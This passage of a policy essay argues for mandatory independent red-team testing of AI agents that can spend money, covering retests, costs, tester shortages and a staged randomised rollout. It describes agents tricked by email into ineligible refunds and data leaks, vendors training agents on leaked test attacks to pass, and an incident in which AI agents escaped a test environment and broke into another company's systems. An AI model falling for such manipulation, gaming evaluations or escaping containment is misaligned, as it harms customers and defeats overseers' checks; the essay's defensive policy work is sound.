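| Use a mailbox or tool outside its declared permissions | Never |
| Refund an ineligible order to the original card | In at most 1% of the tester's attempts, with a total of $400 a day |

Suppose that in 600 attempts the agent pays nine ineligible refunds (1.5%) and twice sends a customer's address to the tester. It has failed on both counts. The tester tells the vendor, the shop and the supervisor that day. Within 24 hours, at every shop that uses this combination, the vendor stops the agent from emailing order details and from paying refunds requested by email. The chat window keeps working as before.

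The vendor repairs the leak by making the email tool reply only to the address on the order. It also trains the agent to ignore claims that a manager has approved a refund. In the retest, the tester repeats each of the 11 successful attacks 20 times, so that if an attack fails every time, the result is unlikely to be luck. The tester then tries new attacks.

Suppose the leak is gone, but new wordings still produce bad refunds in 2% of attempts. The agent may now answer customers' questions about orders by email, but a person must approve each refund requested that way. If the shop gets 30 such requests a week and each takes three minutes, approving them takes 90 minutes a week. The public record shows the restriction, and the vendor can apply for another retest when it has a better repair. A shop can tolerate this restriction, so a regulator is more likely to impose it.

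### Objections to a mandate

Testing is expensive for small firms. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the most basic audit of a frontier system could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. A test of one agent should be much cheaper, but a shop with eight employees still couldn't afford its own. Testing the vendor's product instead would spread the cost across its customers, but small vendors have fewer customers to share it. At $60,000 a test, a vendor with 2,000 customers pays $30 per customer, and one with 20 pays $3,000. A levy based on revenue or an exemption for agents with very low spending limits would reduce this disadvantage, though the duty would probably still favour large vendors somewhat.

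Skilled testers are also scarce. According to Brundage and colleagues, the organisations that specialise in evaluating frontier AI safety probably have only a few hundred full-time employees. If 300 of them spent 46 weeks a year testing, and each test took three people four weeks, they could complete 1,150 tests a year. That might cover the main products but not every business that uses one. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* adds that enforcement will be weak if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the regulated companies.

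The shortage already affects important cases. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days to investigate. They could not query the main model, and Charnock and colleagues report that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A regulator should therefore start with the riskiest products and train ordinary penetration testers, whose industry is much larger, to test AI agents.

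A vendor may also train its agent to pass the test. If the vendor has every past attack, its agent can learn to refuse those messages and still fall for others. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists leaks of evaluation material as an open problem for continuous red teaming. Results on familiar cases can be misleading. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The vendor needs old attacks for its reruns, so the tester should keep a second set private and replace it regularly. Brundage and colleagues also suggest planting marked items in the private set, which would help reveal whether a company had trained on it.

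Law also changes slowly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that standards often take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. The medical device law avoids this problem because penetration tests appear only in FDA's guidance. A law on AI agents could likewise set the goal, require an independent tester and a retest, and leave the methods to guidance. Vendors would have less certainty, but they would not spend years passing tests against obsolete attacks.

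Even a good test can give false assurance. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do embedded evaluations itself, but the timing of the incident supports it. A vendor that passed would also be tempted to advertise its agent as "certified secure". The rule could forbid that phrase and require the vendor to state the number of attack attempts and the date of the test instead.

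Some critics would prefer to rely on liability instead of mandatory testing. If vendors had to pay for the damage their agents cause, they could decide which tests were worth the money, and insurers would charge careless vendors more. This could work well for an agent that pays $50,000 invoices. It is less convincing for a $200 refund or a leaked address, because few victims will sue over so little and many will never learn what happened. A small vendor may also be unable to pay for the damage from a large failure.

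Voluntary testing has a mixed record, and it lets companies avoid tests that could produce unwelcome results. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) presents audits as a way for companies to earn the trust of customers and investors, and no law required METR's pilot at Anthropic. But in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

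Brundage and colleagues see government purchasing as a middle option, in which agencies buy only from companies that have passed an audit. This would be a sensible first step for AI agents too. A mandate is easiest to justify where the harm falls on people who never chose the agent, such as the shop's customers.

### How a regulator could learn whether the duty works

The regulator could introduce the duty in stages and draw lots for the order, which would make the rollout a randomised trial. Suppose 300 vendors sell agents that can spend money. The duty would apply to 100 of them in January, another 100 the next January and the rest a year later. After the first year, independent testers would record how many attempts it takes to get each group's products to do something harmful. Vendors still waiting might improve early, which would make the duty's effect look smaller than it is. With so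 few testers, the regulator would have to start in stages anyway, so the experiment would add little to the cost.

Random assignment would reveal differences between testers. Suppose one firm passes 95% of repairs at the first retest and another passes 60%. If vendors had chosen their testers, the first firm might simply have had better clients. With random assignment and enough tests by each firm, the gap probably comes from the firms' own standards or skill. The three-firm shortlist would weaken this comparison, so the regulator should assign some tests entirely at random.

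Brundage and colleagues suggest checking audits by having a second auditor repeat them with the same access. Two independent tests also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both testers missed. Suppose the first tester finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds ten, and six are the same. The first tester found six of the second's ten, or 60%. If that is also the first tester's success rate for all weaknesses, the total is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. Together the two found 16, so they missed about four. The number missed is probably higher, because both testers tend to find the easy ones.

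The regulator should publish how many repairs pass their first retest, how many weaknesses return within a year and how long each power stays switched off. A rising pass rate could mean better repairs or more lenient testers. To tell which, the regulator could occasionally give testers a product whose repair it knows to be faulty and publish how many testers notice the fault.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors record their questions and measures before they see any results. A regulator could do the same by announcing, before the first group starts, what would count as failure. It could, for example, commit to dropping the outside tests if attackers beat the first group's products as quickly as they beat the products of vendors still waiting to start.
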